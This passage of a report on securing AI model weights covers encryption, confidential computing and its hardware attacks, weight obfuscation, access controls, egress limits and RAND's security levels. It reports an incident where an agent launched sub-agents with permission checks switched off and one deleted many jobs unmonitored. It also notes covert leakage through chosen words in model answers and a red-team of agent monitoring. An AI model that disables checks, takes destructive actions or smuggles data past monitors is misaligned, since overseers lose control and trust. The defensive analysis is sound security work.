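4. When a server needs the model, it downloads the files and the encrypted data key. It sends the encrypted data key to the key service, along with its own credential.
5. The service checks whether this identity may use the master key. If so, it logs the request, decrypts the data key and returns it.
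6. The server decrypts the weights into its memory.

Only 32 bytes travel to the key service, however large the model is. The owner can also replace the master key by re-encrypting just those 32 bytes, not the 140 GB of weights.

A thief who steals a disk or a backup gets the encrypted weights and the encrypted data key. A 32-byte key has 2^256 possible values. At a billion billion guesses per second, finding it would take about 2 × 10^51 years on average, so the files are useless to the thief.

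A thief with the server's credential can carry out steps 4 to 6. Many storage services decrypt data automatically, which is why Google's default encryption did not stop Unit 42 from copying models in the *ModeLeak* tests.

Envelope encryption helps if the owner grants permission to read the files separately from permission to use the master key, because a thief then needs both. The owner can also disable the master key after a break-in, which makes any copies that are still encrypted useless but has no effect on copies the thief has already decrypted.

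### In a running machine

Once a server has decrypted the weights, its administrator can read them in memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. Intel's older SGX protects a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The processor encrypts data on its way to the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back, with a key that no software on the machine can read. It also blocks access by the hypervisor, the program that manages the virtual machines and normally has full control over them.

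The owner still needs to know that a distant machine really has this protection before sending it a key. Attestation provides the evidence:

1. The owner gives the key service a list of approved software, in the form of hashes.
2. When the virtual machine starts, the processor calculates a hash of the software it loads, called the launch measurement.
3. The virtual machine generates a key pair and requests a report containing the measurement and its new public key. The processor signs the report with a key that Intel or AMD has certified.
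4. The GPU produces a signed report of its own.
5. The key service checks the signatures, compares the measurement with its list and rejects hardware with known flaws.
6. If everything matches, the service encrypts the data key with the virtual machine's public key and sends it.

A stolen credential is no longer enough, because the request must also come from a protected machine running approved software. The thief has to forge an attestation report, get malicious software onto the approved list, or exploit a flaw in software that is already on it. Attestation identifies a program but doesn't show that the program is safe. A server running the version of Triton in which Wiz found a vulnerability could pass attestation, and an attacker could then exploit the flaw from outside.

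Recent NVIDIA GPUs extend the protection across the PCIe link. As Asad and Grunseid describe, the driver encrypts data inside the protected virtual machine before it crosses the link. Commands to the GPU go through a separate encrypted channel, and the links between GPUs are encrypted too. A recording like the one in *Hermes Attack* would therefore contain only encrypted data. An eavesdropper could still see when data moved and how much, and could estimate the model's size from that, but couldn't rebuild the model.

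Asad and Grunseid also describe the working system they used for their speed tests, a server with eight GPUs. The model runs inside a TDX virtual machine, and a remote party can check Intel's and NVIDIA's reports together. The GPUs release the keys for their encrypted sessions only after this check succeeds. An owner's key service would naturally release the data key at the same point. The weights then travel to the GPUs over the encrypted PCIe link. MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion parameters, ran on four GPUs at 94% of its speed on eight, so they advise using no more GPUs than a model needs, to avoid the extra encrypted traffic. They measured only performance and assumed the hardware was secure.

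### What the protection costs in speed

The slowdown depends heavily on how the operator uses the GPU. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) tested an NVIDIA H100 that repeatedly switched between language models. It handled 45% to 70% more work without protection, so turning protection on reduced its output by 31% to 41%. Most of the loss came from encrypting and decrypting models as they moved onto the GPU. A server that loads one model and keeps it there would avoid most of that work.

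In 2026, Asad and Grunseid found much smaller losses, about 1% to 3%, on servers of this kind with well-configured software. They traced most of the avoidable slowdown to the encrypted command channel. Sending one command took 15.7 microseconds with protection and 3.45 without it. Their test program imitated a language model and sent about 181 commands for each step of generating text. Protection made each step take 2.41 times as long when the program sent the commands one at a time, but only 1.04 times as long when it recorded the whole step in advance and sent it as a single bundle. On one GPU, bundling the commands and adapting the serving software cut the loss to less than 1%.

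An operator may also need spare capacity for busy periods. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) tested two sizes of language model and found a fairly stable loss of throughput, but the larger model could reach its limit with fewer simultaneous requests when protection was on. Starting up also takes longer, though this hardly matters for a service that runs for weeks. At the encrypted path's 10 GB per second for each GPU, a 140 GB model split over two GPUs needs at least seven seconds to load, compared with little more than one second over unencrypted PCIe 5.0 links.

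### Attacks on the protected hardware

Confidential computing has a weakness in how server processors encrypt their memory. Chuang, Seto and colleagues explain in *TEE.fail* that Intel's earlier chips for personal computers had stronger encryption but could protect only 512 MB. To protect up to 1 TB, Intel switched to a simpler method that always produces the same encrypted output for the same data at the same address.

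Exploiting this requires an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. Earlier researchers had estimated that such equipment cost around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 using second-hand parts, tweezers and a soldering iron. The attacker must also control the machine's operating system.

The attack stole the signing key that makes attestation trustworthy, using a single signature. To sign something, the processor picks a secret one-time number and uses it a few bits at a time to look up values in a table in memory. The attacker records the encrypted form of every value in the table, then matches it with what the processor fetches. If each lookup uses 4 bits, the table has 16 values, and 64 matches reveal a 256-bit number. Anyone who knows this number and the finished signature can calculate the signing key.

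With the signing key, an attacker can sign a report that an unprotected machine is protected and running approved software. A key service that accepted the report would send the attacker the model's data key. The signing key can come from a processor the attacker bought, unless the service accepts only particular machines. Chuang and colleagues came close to stealing a model this way. They ran the front end of a language-model service without protection and still passed NVIDIA's attestation, using a GPU report from a different computer.

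*Battering RAM*, also from October 2025, is cheaper but works only on older DDR4 memory. Its interposer cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, where some of the researchers work. The interposer behaves normally while the machine starts, then redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls. Intel (2025) confirms that this gave the researchers read and write access to memory protected by SGX. In the same period, *WireTap* took a signing key from a DDR4 machine in under 45 minutes with less than $1,000 of equipment, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*.

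The newer DDR5 memory blocks the redirection trick, but *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes another attack that uses $159 of parts. An interposer makes the memory module discard a write and suppresses the error signal, so the old contents stay in place. The processor can't detect this because the old encrypted data still decrypts correctly.

On Intel's TDX, the researchers used this technique on the page tables, which record where each virtual machine's memory is. Intel's trusted firmware clears a new table by writing empty entries. When the interposer drops those writes, entries the attacker prepared earlier remain, and the attacker's own virtual machine can reach any address. The researchers then switched a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, copied its memory unencrypted and restored the original settings. Each attempt to switch modes had a 50% chance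 of working, so at least one of five attempts would succeed about 97% of the time. A copy of a model server's memory would include any weights still there, and the data key unless the software had erased it.

The researchers also gave their own virtual machine the launch measurement of a legitimate one, so it passed attestation. TDX's optional stricter mode prevents the debug attack but not this forgery. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the researchers call DDRop the first interposer attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system.

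Some attacks need no equipment, which makes them more useful to a dishonest cloud operator or an intruder who has taken over the hypervisor. In September 2026, XCA's *Mior* described one on AMD's SEV-SNP. The attack changes how data is routed inside the processor so that AMD's security chip writes to a device the attacker controls instead of to memory. The chip's startup checks succeed, but the table that records who owns each part of memory is never properly set up. The hypervisor can then read protected memory or forge reports. *SKYFALL* recovers data from AMD's protected virtual machines through traces left in the processor's cache.

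| Attack | Disclosed | Equipment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *WireTap* | September 2025 | Under $1,000; DDR4 | SGX signing key |
| *Battering RAM* | October 2025 | About $50; DDR4 | Access to memory protected by SGX; also breaks SEV-SNP |
| *TEE.fail* | October 2025 | Under $1,000; DDR5 | Intel signing key, forged SGX and TDX reports; other keys from SEV-SNP machines |
| *DDRop* | September 2026 | $159; DDR5 | Unencrypted memory of a TDX machine, forged TDX reports; also affects SGX and SEV-SNP |
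| *Mior* | September 2026 | None | Access to SEV-SNP memory, forged reports |
| *SKYFALL* | 2026 | None | Data from SEV-SNP machines |

Most of these demonstrations targeted keys or general access to memory, but HyperTheft, a 2024 attack listed in a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk, extracted model weights by observing encrypted memory.

Attestation can also fail because of how a connection uses it. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar examined attested TLS, which combines attestation with TLS, and found that an attacker could divert a connection to a compromised machine after the client had checked a genuine one. None of the seven methods they tried for tying the attestation report to the connection prevented this, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The affected systems include Meta's Private Processing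 for WhatsApp. A key service with the same weakness could send a model's data key to the wrong machine.

### What the makers have fixed

Intel and AMD say that their products were never meant to resist this kind of physical attack. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) leaves the company's earlier position unchanged, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) rules out a fix. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, a software update can't change how existing processors encrypt memory. They expect interposers to remain a threat for the foreseeable future. Almost a year later, *DDRop* worked on updated Intel machines.

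AMD has made at least one exception. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* reports that in December 2025 the company released updates against a different physical attack, which could run unauthorised code on its security chip. AMD considered that attack out of scope too.

Owners can limit the damage by releasing keys only to machines in known, guarded buildings, or only to a list of individual processors. Some services began doing this after *TEE.fail*. This is sensible, but it requires trusting the data centre's guards and technicians, and many customers bought confidential computing to avoid trusting the operator. De Meulemeester and colleagues note that an insider, a tampered delivery or a legal order could give an attacker the brief access they need.

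Encryption still helps a lot in a well-guarded data centre, where it stops a remote intruder with an administrator's password from just reading the model out of memory. It helps much less when the model runs on a customer's premises. The interposers cost no more than $1,000, the budget of RAND's lowest class of attacker, though using one probably takes more skill than that class has.

### Shielding only part of a model

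Phones and many small devices have a protected area in their main processor but none in their GPU. Running a whole model in that area can be around 50 times slower, so designers have tried keeping a small, sensitive part of the model there and running the rest on the GPU, where the device's owner can read it.

Zhang, Gong and colleagues tested five such designs in *No Privacy Left Outside* (2023). Their attacker takes a public model of the same type and replaces its weights with the protected model's wherever those are exposed. The attacker then trains this hybrid on the protected model's answers to queries, which number fewer than 1% of the training examples. The table shows the accuracy of stolen copies of one image classifier, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-100, a set of pictures in 100 categories. The last column averages results across 12 combinations of models and datasets.

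| Design | What it protects | Copy's accuracy | Average, relative to full protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 81.63% | 4.28× |
| DarkneTZ | Last layer | 70.11% | 3.92× |
| Serdab | First four layers | 78.01% | 4.03× |
| Magnitude | Largest 1% of weights | 74.84% | 3.91× |
| SOTER | Random 20% of layers | 79.28% | 3.76× |
| ShadowNet | Simple operations; the other layers are disguised | 78.51% | 4.28× |
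| TEESlice | Small private additions to a public model | 10.90% | 1.23× |
| Full protection | Whole model | 15.41% | 1.00× |

The first five designs were little better than no protection. Their developers trained the whole model on private data before deciding what to hide, so the exposed layers had also learned from that data. Hiding more layers helps, but the amount needed was unpredictable. For AlexNet, the approach that hides the last layers had to hide all of the computation for CIFAR-100 but only 39% for another image dataset.

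Zhang and colleagues designed TEESlice so that the GPU never holds weights trained on private data. It leaves a public model unchanged, trains small additions on the private data, and runs all the additions in the protected area. In tests, which covered only image classifiers, TEESlice matched the security of the other designs with less than a tenth of the computing in the protected area and no loss of accuracy.

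For language models, designers have mostly tried disguising the weights. The GPU multiplies the input X by disguised weights, and the protected area removes the effect of the disguise:

X × (W + R) − X × R = X × W

Here W is the real weights and R is random numbers. If R is completely random, the disguise is secure, but calculating X × R takes as long as calculating X × W, so using the GPU saves no work. Practical designs therefore use simpler disguises, and researchers keep finding ways to break them.

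*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes an attack on designs that make all their noise by mixing a few fixed patterns. A mixture of ten patterns can vary in only ten independent ways, while the data passing through a layer may contain thousands of numbers. By observing enough inputs, an attacker can work out which variation is noise and remove it. The attack recovered the secrets of one layer of the language model LLaMA-3 8B in about six minutes. At that rate, all 32 layers would take a little over three hours. The attack needs no public model for comparison, and it also worked at the scale of 405 billion parameters.

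*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed that many published methods for disguising a model's weights combine the same four steps: shuffling the columns of weights, scaling them, altering a few entries and adding a simple pattern. Shuffling and scaling don't change the direction of any column. For example, a column (3, 4) multiplied by 2 becomes (6, 8), which points the same way. If the owner started from a public model, the attacker can match each disguised column to the public column with the most similar direction. The other two steps only partly hide these directions.

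Zhou and colleagues' attack, Collapse, produced accurate copies of models protected by ArrowCloak, TSQP and LoRO, three disguises published in 2025. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) describes a separate attack on ArrowCloak. Zhou and colleagues also propose stronger disguises, which made the copies about as accurate as those an attacker could get from queries alone. They tested these disguises only against Collapse in its existing form and don't claim they will resist new attacks. Given how quickly the earlier designs failed, an owner shouldn't rely on a disguise alone to protect a valuable model.

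Homomorphic encryption would avoid the problem by letting a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Saini and colleagues consider it often too slow for language models that have to respond quickly. A related method splits the data among several computers so that none holds all of it. In 2023, a system of this kind called PUMA took about five minutes to produce one token with a 7-billion-parameter model. Later systems may be faster, but a chat service has to produce many tokens per second.

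### Recorded traffic and future decryption

An agency can record encrypted traffic today and store it until decryption becomes possible. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA has warned that adversaries are already doing this. A large enough quantum computer could recover the key for a whole session from the messages in its Diffie-Hellman exchange. AES with 32-byte keys is much safer, because the best known quantum attack would still need around 2^128 steps. A stolen disk encrypted with AES is therefore at less risk than a recorded download that relied on Diffie-Hellman.

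ML-KEM, one of the new key-agreement methods designed to resist quantum computers, is an American standard. In November 2026, Anthropic published a new quantum attack on the type of mathematics behind it. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a panel of cryptographers, found that the attack needs vastly more computation against ML-KEM than earlier attacks that were already impractical. On December 2, US security agencies said that AI companies had found weaknesses in some encryption now in use, but that these posed no immediate and widespread threat. The next day, the American standards agency NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its standards and urged organisations to "aggressively accelerate" the move to them, starting with critical systems.

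Most models recorded in encrypted form will probably lose their value before anyone can decrypt them. An American executive order sets a 2030 deadline for government bodies to change key agreement on their most valuable systems. A 2026 model decrypted in 2030 would be four years old, and free models would probably have overtaken it long before. Some models stay sensitive for longer because they have memorised private data or are built into a military sensor or factory machine that is used for a decade or more.

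Owners of such models should change their key agreement first. Certificates are less urgent, because someone who learns to forge a signature in 2035 can't use it to intercept a download from 2026. CIRG encourages combining methods based on different mathematics. For example, a TLS connection can combine ML-KEM with an elliptic-curve method, so that an eavesdropper has to break both. This adds only a kilobyte or two to each connection, which is negligible beside a 140 GB model.

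### Which protection works against which thief

The table assumes that the owner has set up each protection correctly and that the credential thief has a working copy of a model server's credential.

| Protection | Network eavesdropper | File thief | Credential thief | Cloud operator | Holder of the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLS | Strong on every link it covers | None | None; mutual TLS helps if the thief lacks the server's private key | None on the server itself | None |
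| Envelope encryption | Strong if the files stay encrypted until they reach the server | Strong | None if the credential permits use of the master key | Weak, because the operator can read the running server's memory | Weak once the machine has decrypted the model |
| Confidential computing, with keys released after attestation | Strong on the encrypted links | Strong while the data key stays protected | Strong, unless the thief can exploit or replace the approved software | Good against ordinary administrators; weaker against hardware or hypervisor attacks | Weak against a skilled attacker with an interposer |
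| Partial shielding | None without TLS | Depends on how the owner stores the exposed part | Depends on the permissions | Weak in most published designs | Weak in most published designs; TEESlice did well in its own tests |

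## Which access controls limit who can copy a model?

A thief whose credential permits decryption can copy an encrypted model, so the owner has to limit how many people and programs hold such a credential and how much data anyone can take out with it.

### Permissions and credentials

Least privilege means giving each person or program only the permissions its work requires. If each service account in Unit 42's *ModeLeak* test had been able to read only the model it served, the attackers would have copied only the malicious model they had uploaded.

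The rule is hard to maintain because permissions pile up as people change jobs and projects end. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a security drive that began in April 2026, which included reducing the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights. Standing access is always on, so a thief who takes over such an account can use it at any time. The alternative is to grant access for one task and let it expire.

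Credentials can expire too, and an owner can bind them to a single machine:

1. The server's security chip generates a key pair and never releases the private key.
2. The server proves its identity to a login service. The service issues a token that is valid for an hour and names the server's public key.
3. The server signs each request for a file with its private key.
4. The storage service checks the token, the time and the signature before it sends anything.

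A token leaked in published code is then useless, because it has probably expired and whoever finds it cannot produce the signature. Like mutual TLS, this does not stop an intruder who controls the server. Expiry does little to stop that intruder either, because a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can carry 4.5 TB in an hour.

Anthropic makes privileged cloud identities log in again every hour and rejects privileged operations from unapproved locations, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report of the same name. The post also describes an incident in April 2026, when contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key to Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, which was not open to the public. They had access to that model for about two weeks. Anthropic shut them out within 90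 minutes of learning of the breach, and they did not get any weights.

### Approval by a second person

Two-person approval is meant to stop a lone insider with valid credentials, or an outsider who has taken over one employee's account. The October 2024 entry in Anthropic's public record of its security policy describes how this was to work (Anthropic, 2026). An engineer who wants access to model weights gives a reason, confirms the request with a hardware security key and waits for another employee to approve it. The system then grants temporary access with the fewest permissions needed.

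Anthropic also planned to have a second person review every change to production code. Without that review, an engineer with no access to the weights could alter the serving software, which does have access, to send the weights out.

The benefit depends on how many people can make and approve requests. Suppose, for illustration, that each person with access has an independent 1% chance per year of deciding to steal the model or losing control of their account.

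| People with access | Chance that at least one is compromised | Chance that at least two are |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 1.7% |
| 200 | 87% | 60% |

Requiring a second approver cuts the risk by more than 90% when 20 people have access, but by only about a third when 200 do. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how many people should have access. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the owner reduces the number to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. The calculation favours a small group, but it overstates the benefit of two-person approval if colleagues who trust each other approve requests without reading them, because a thief then needs only one account.

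### Using a model without reading it

Most employees who work with a model don't need a copy of its weights. They can send questions, tests or training data to a service that holds the weights. The service returns answers or scores and stores any newly trained version in the same protected place. RAND recommends that the code behind such an interface offer only simple forms of access and use as little outside software as possible, since every extra feature may contain a flaw. Researchers who study a model's inner workings need to see more than its answers, so they will ask for exceptions. Each exception gives a thief more access to exploit.

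An interface protects only the copies behind it, so a thief can instead take a copy that an engineer left in a test storage bucket. RAND therefore recommends that owners gather all copies on a limited number of monitored systems, and treats this as a precondition for many other controls. A popular service still needs a copy on every serving machine, but the owner can set up those machines so that employees do not normally log in to them.

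A company that hosts other people's models also has to separate its customers. If each customer has its own storage, service account and encryption key, a thief with one customer's credential can reach only that customer's models. This separation would have helped Fireworks less, because the intruder there used the company's internal credentials. To protect against misuse of internal credentials, a host needs to place the same limits on its own staff that a model's owner would. A customer with a valuable model can also pay for dedicated machines, so that a program that escapes from another customer's container is not on the same machine as the model.

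### Logs and alarms

Some thieves will have all the permissions they need, so the owner can only try to detect them. A useful log records who read which file, from where, and how much data they transferred out. An alarm checks each log entry against a rule and can flag a serving account that reads its model from an unfamiliar address.

Staff learn to ignore an alarm that goes off too often. Anthropic's 2024 plan included decoys, such as files of fake model weights. Nobody has a legitimate reason to open these, so almost every alarm they raise is worth investigating. Logs also need protection, because an administrator who steals a model could delete the entries that prove it. For its higher security levels, RAND calls for hardware that prevents this deletion.

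AI agents now do much of the work inside AI companies, often with an employee's permissions, and monitoring has not kept up. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of some old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. No monitoring covered the employee's AI use or those agents, so Anthropic found out only because the jobs were gone, and an agent that copied a file would not have left such an obvious sign.

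### Limits on outgoing data

An egress limit caps how much data may leave a system in a given time. It takes advantage of the size of the weights:

time to copy a model = size of the files ÷ permitted speed

| Permitted speed | 1 TB model | 140 GB model | 300 MB adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 2 minutes | under a second |
| 1 MB per second | 11.6 days | 39 hours | 5 minutes |
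| 100 kB per second | 116 days | 16 days | 50 minutes |

Text answers are small, so even a limit of 100 kB per second on outgoing data allows about 30 answers of 3 kB every second. A service that sends 1,000 such answers a second needs 3 MB per second, which would let an intruder copy 1 TB in less than four days. It is better to limit each server separately. A server that generates 5,000 tokens per second, at about 4 bytes each, needs only 20 kB per second, and copying 1 TB at that rate would take 19 months. But each group of machines that runs the model has its own copy, so an intruder who controlled a hundred such servers could take a different hundredth of the model from each and finish in under six days. The owner therefore also has to monitor the total data leaving all the servers.

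The delay helps only if someone notices the theft in time. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced what it called preliminary egress limits, along with systems that block suspicious traffic when its volume is unusual. It expects to lower the limits until a thief would find it very hard to get the weights out unnoticed, even after breaking into much of its network. To set the limits, the company also had to find out which data was leaving its systems and why. By August 2026, it had set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, so only approved connections work.

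Thieves have several ways to weaken a limit:

- **Compression.** Rounding each parameter from 1 byte to half a byte halves the copying time. A thief may accept more damage to the model than a paying customer would, and repair some of it with further training.
- **Slow leaks.** A thief who controls a server can stay below the level that sets off an alarm, or hide data in ordinary answers. Choosing between two equally suitable words, for example, can encode one bit. In 2025, Rinberg and colleagues proposed recalculating answers on a trusted machine to catch such choices. In their test on a model with 30 billion parameters, this would have slowed the thief more than 200 times.
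- **Large legitimate outputs.** A 60 MB video is as big as 20,000 text answers of 3 kB, so a video service can't have a very low limit. The owner also needs a fast connection to send the model to a new data centre, and a thief will try to use it.
- **Physical removal.** The limit has no effect on someone who walks out with a disk.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about egress limits. Some considered them extremely useful and barely disruptive to legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Their usefulness probably depends on the service. An egress limit works well for a very large model that produces only text, but it gives a small adapter almost no protection.

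### RAND's five security levels

In 2024, RAND defined security levels SL1 to SL5, one for each of its five classes of attacker. It assigned each protective measure to the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly carry out the attack the measure prevents. Each level also includes all the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attacks it should withstand | Main measures it adds for weights |
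|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur and untargeted attacks (OC1) | Least privilege, access logs, login with more than a password, encryption as far as practical |
| SL2 | Moderate efforts by professional hackers (OC2) | Weights only on servers, encrypted transfers, a central key service, hardware login keys, monitoring of copies, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies and insiders (OC3) | Dedicated storage devices, restricted interfaces, approval by several people, a programme against insider threats, decoys |
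| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups (OC4) | Isolated storage, output limits built into hardware, confidential computing, a delay for review, a ban on personal devices near the machines |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, strong defences against side channels, extremely reliable suppliers only |

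RAND also calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. An attacker who exploits an unknown software flaw may get through one layer, but should then face another that does not depend on the same software.

SL2 leaves out insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a company at that level. A company with good passwords, up-to-date software and encrypted disks may therefore have little protection against its own staff. Strength in one area does not make up for a gap in another. For example, updating software does not stop a thief who can bribe an engineer.

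RAND said in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. A deployed model is especially difficult to protect because it has to answer requests from the internet, so its owner can't keep every copy on an isolated network. RAND suggested developing special hardware that would hold the weights and offer only the few functions needed to run a model.

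RAND based the levels on literature and interviews with 32 experts, and did not test them by attacking real systems. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. They disagreed more about the higher levels. Some believed that SL3 would already stop every attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND describes the levels as a rough guide, not a standard that a company can be certified against.

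### What protecting weights leaves exposed

A company that protects its weights perfectly could still have its training methods stolen. In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended RAND's approach to these "algorithmic insights", listing 44 methods of attack and defining five levels of their own, ISL1 to ISL5.

Better methods let a developer reach the same performance with less computing. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing that language models needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months. Two years at that rate cuts it to about an eighth, so a thief who obtained two years' worth of secret methods could avoid most of the computing needed for a new model.

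Egress limits do not stop people from leaking ideas, because a 2 kB description passes through a 100 kB per second limit in a fiftieth of a second. The experts in the study rated human threats as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including employees who reveal something by accident at a conference. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore build their levels around compartmentalisation, dividing information so that few people know a whole method.

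The first two levels are mostly ordinary good practice. ISL3 adds formal classification of information and programmes against insider threats. At ISL4 and ISL5, a company may need shielded rooms, government-style vetting, and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. These would interfere with daily work more than equivalent protection for weights, because researchers have to talk about methods but can run a model without seeing its weights. A company can also choose a different level for each, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for methods.

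### What the leading developers say they do

Anthropic has published the most detail about its access controls. In May 2025, it activated a set of protections called ASL-3, with more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval and a rule that employees' computers run only approved software. The protections are meant to stop sophisticated attackers who do not work for a state. Eight days earlier, the company had amended its policy so that the standard did not have to protect against sophisticated insiders. The policy had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

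According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the protections still did not cover sophisticated insiders or states that attack through chains of previously unknown flaws. Anthropic said that no leading developer, including itself, could withstand such attackers. It listed ten controls, such as limits on outbound network traffic, hardware security keys and divided networks, but withheld the caveats on six without revealing which six.

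Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that the industry adopt security of roughly SL4 once models can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, or can automate AI research. For models that can automate research, it also recommends controls that apply to every insider, including the chief executive. Anthropic does not commit to following these recommendations unless its competitors do too, because it believes that if careful developers stopped to improve security, the least careful ones would set the pace of development.

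Anthropic has a separate goal of making most of a list of major security improvements by July 2027. It is also exploring more ambitious ideas, but said in May 2026 that it doubted isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have described their approaches in less detail. In June 2024, OpenAI wrote that access to storage with sensitive weights required approval from several people, and that its research systems could send data only to approved internet addresses. Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends about SL2 for models that could give significant help with biological or cyber attacks, SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. These recommendations are for the whole field and don't show which level the company's own systems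 have reached.

### What an ordinary company can do

A business that deploys its own model faces fewer state spies and has a smaller security team. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* lists six controls for weights at the deployment stage. One restricts access by role, and another restricts it to authorised staff. A third keeps weights on secure servers instead of local devices, and the other three cover encryption. None requires two-person approval or limits egress, and the six correspond roughly to SL1 and SL2.

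In April 2024, the NSA and other security agencies from the US and four allied countries published *Deploying AI Systems Securely*. They advised organisations to isolate the storage of model weights "aggressively", for example in a protected vault, and to make interfaces return no more data than necessary.

For most companies, permissions are the best place to start. The leaked tokens Lanyado found and the accounts with excessive permissions in *ModeLeak* exposed models without any advanced technique, and a company can address both with functions its cloud provider already offers. Two-person approval adds little work where only a few people handle models. An egress limit makes sense for a company with a large model, but one whose only secret is a small adapter would do better to put the effort elsewhere.

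### Legal duties

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and the physical equipment it runs on. From August 2026, the European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply. Companies that sign it define which attackers they intend to withstand, who must include insiders and non-state outsiders. The code's measures, which resemble SL3, include a register of every device that stores the weights, restricted interfaces, and checks on staff. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one that anyone can download.

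California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish and follow a safety framework that includes how they protect unreleased weights from theft. The law sets no minimum level of security. The fine for a violation is up to $1 million, far less than such a model costs to train. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is similar and is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

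In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed broadening the definition of a critical safety incident to include any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights. This would help fill the gap in public knowledge about thefts, since a company could no longer keep one quiet on the grounds that nobody had been hurt.

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued an export rule that would have required a licence to send the weights of the most powerful closed models to most countries, and would have set security conditions for foreign data centres. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

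### Costs, trust and stronger attackers

Strong access control slows research. During its security drive in 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off training work, and paused most new features. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to normal work by early summer, so much of this disruption was temporary. The lasting delays come from waiting for approvals and working through restricted tools. RAND's experts disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would most harm productivity and collaboration. Well-designed interfaces would reduce that harm by letting researchers run experiments without touching the weights, so they wouldn't have to wait for approval.

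Outsiders also have to take most of these protections on trust. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic promises to make a good argument for its models' safety and then decides for itself whether the argument is good. GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, is more favourable in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It prefers a company that is honest about its limits to one that breaks its written promises, but it worries that competitors will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

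In early 2026, an employee of METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI use and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic has fixed some of them. The test covered only the monitoring of agents, not all the protections on the weights. Hiring skilled outsiders to try to steal the model would be a more direct test. RAND includes such attempts at SL4, and a company could publish whether they succeeded without revealing how its defences work.

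Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in February that a company acting alone would probably find it difficult or impossible to protect itself against state attackers. But RAND notes that even the most advanced states carry out their most expensive operations infrequently. A company whose model can be stolen only through such an operation is safe from many more attackers than one that leaves a key in public code. Delaying a theft also helps, because models go out of date.

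Cheaper automated attacks are a more serious problem for RAND's scale because it classes attackers by their staff and money. Anthropic (2026) reported in September that AI had improved every stage of hacking, and that investigators could no longer use an attack's sophistication to judge who was behind it. GPT-6.2 Astra's cheap break-ins to a simulated company network also suggest that AI is making attackers more capable. A defence that could stop an attacker with $10,000 in 2024 may not stop one with the same budget today. Anthropic also expects the incentive to steal weights to grow as it makes distillation and anonymous access harder.

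Defenders can use the same tools, and Anthropic has its own models search for weaknesses in the isolated environments where it trains and tests them. Some controls also depend less on the attacker's skill than others. A program that finds software flaws quickly is dangerous to a company that relies on up-to-date software, but it can't send 1 TB through a 100 kB per second connection any faster than a human could. It would have to bypass the limit, which is much harder if the limit is built into hardware that software can't change.
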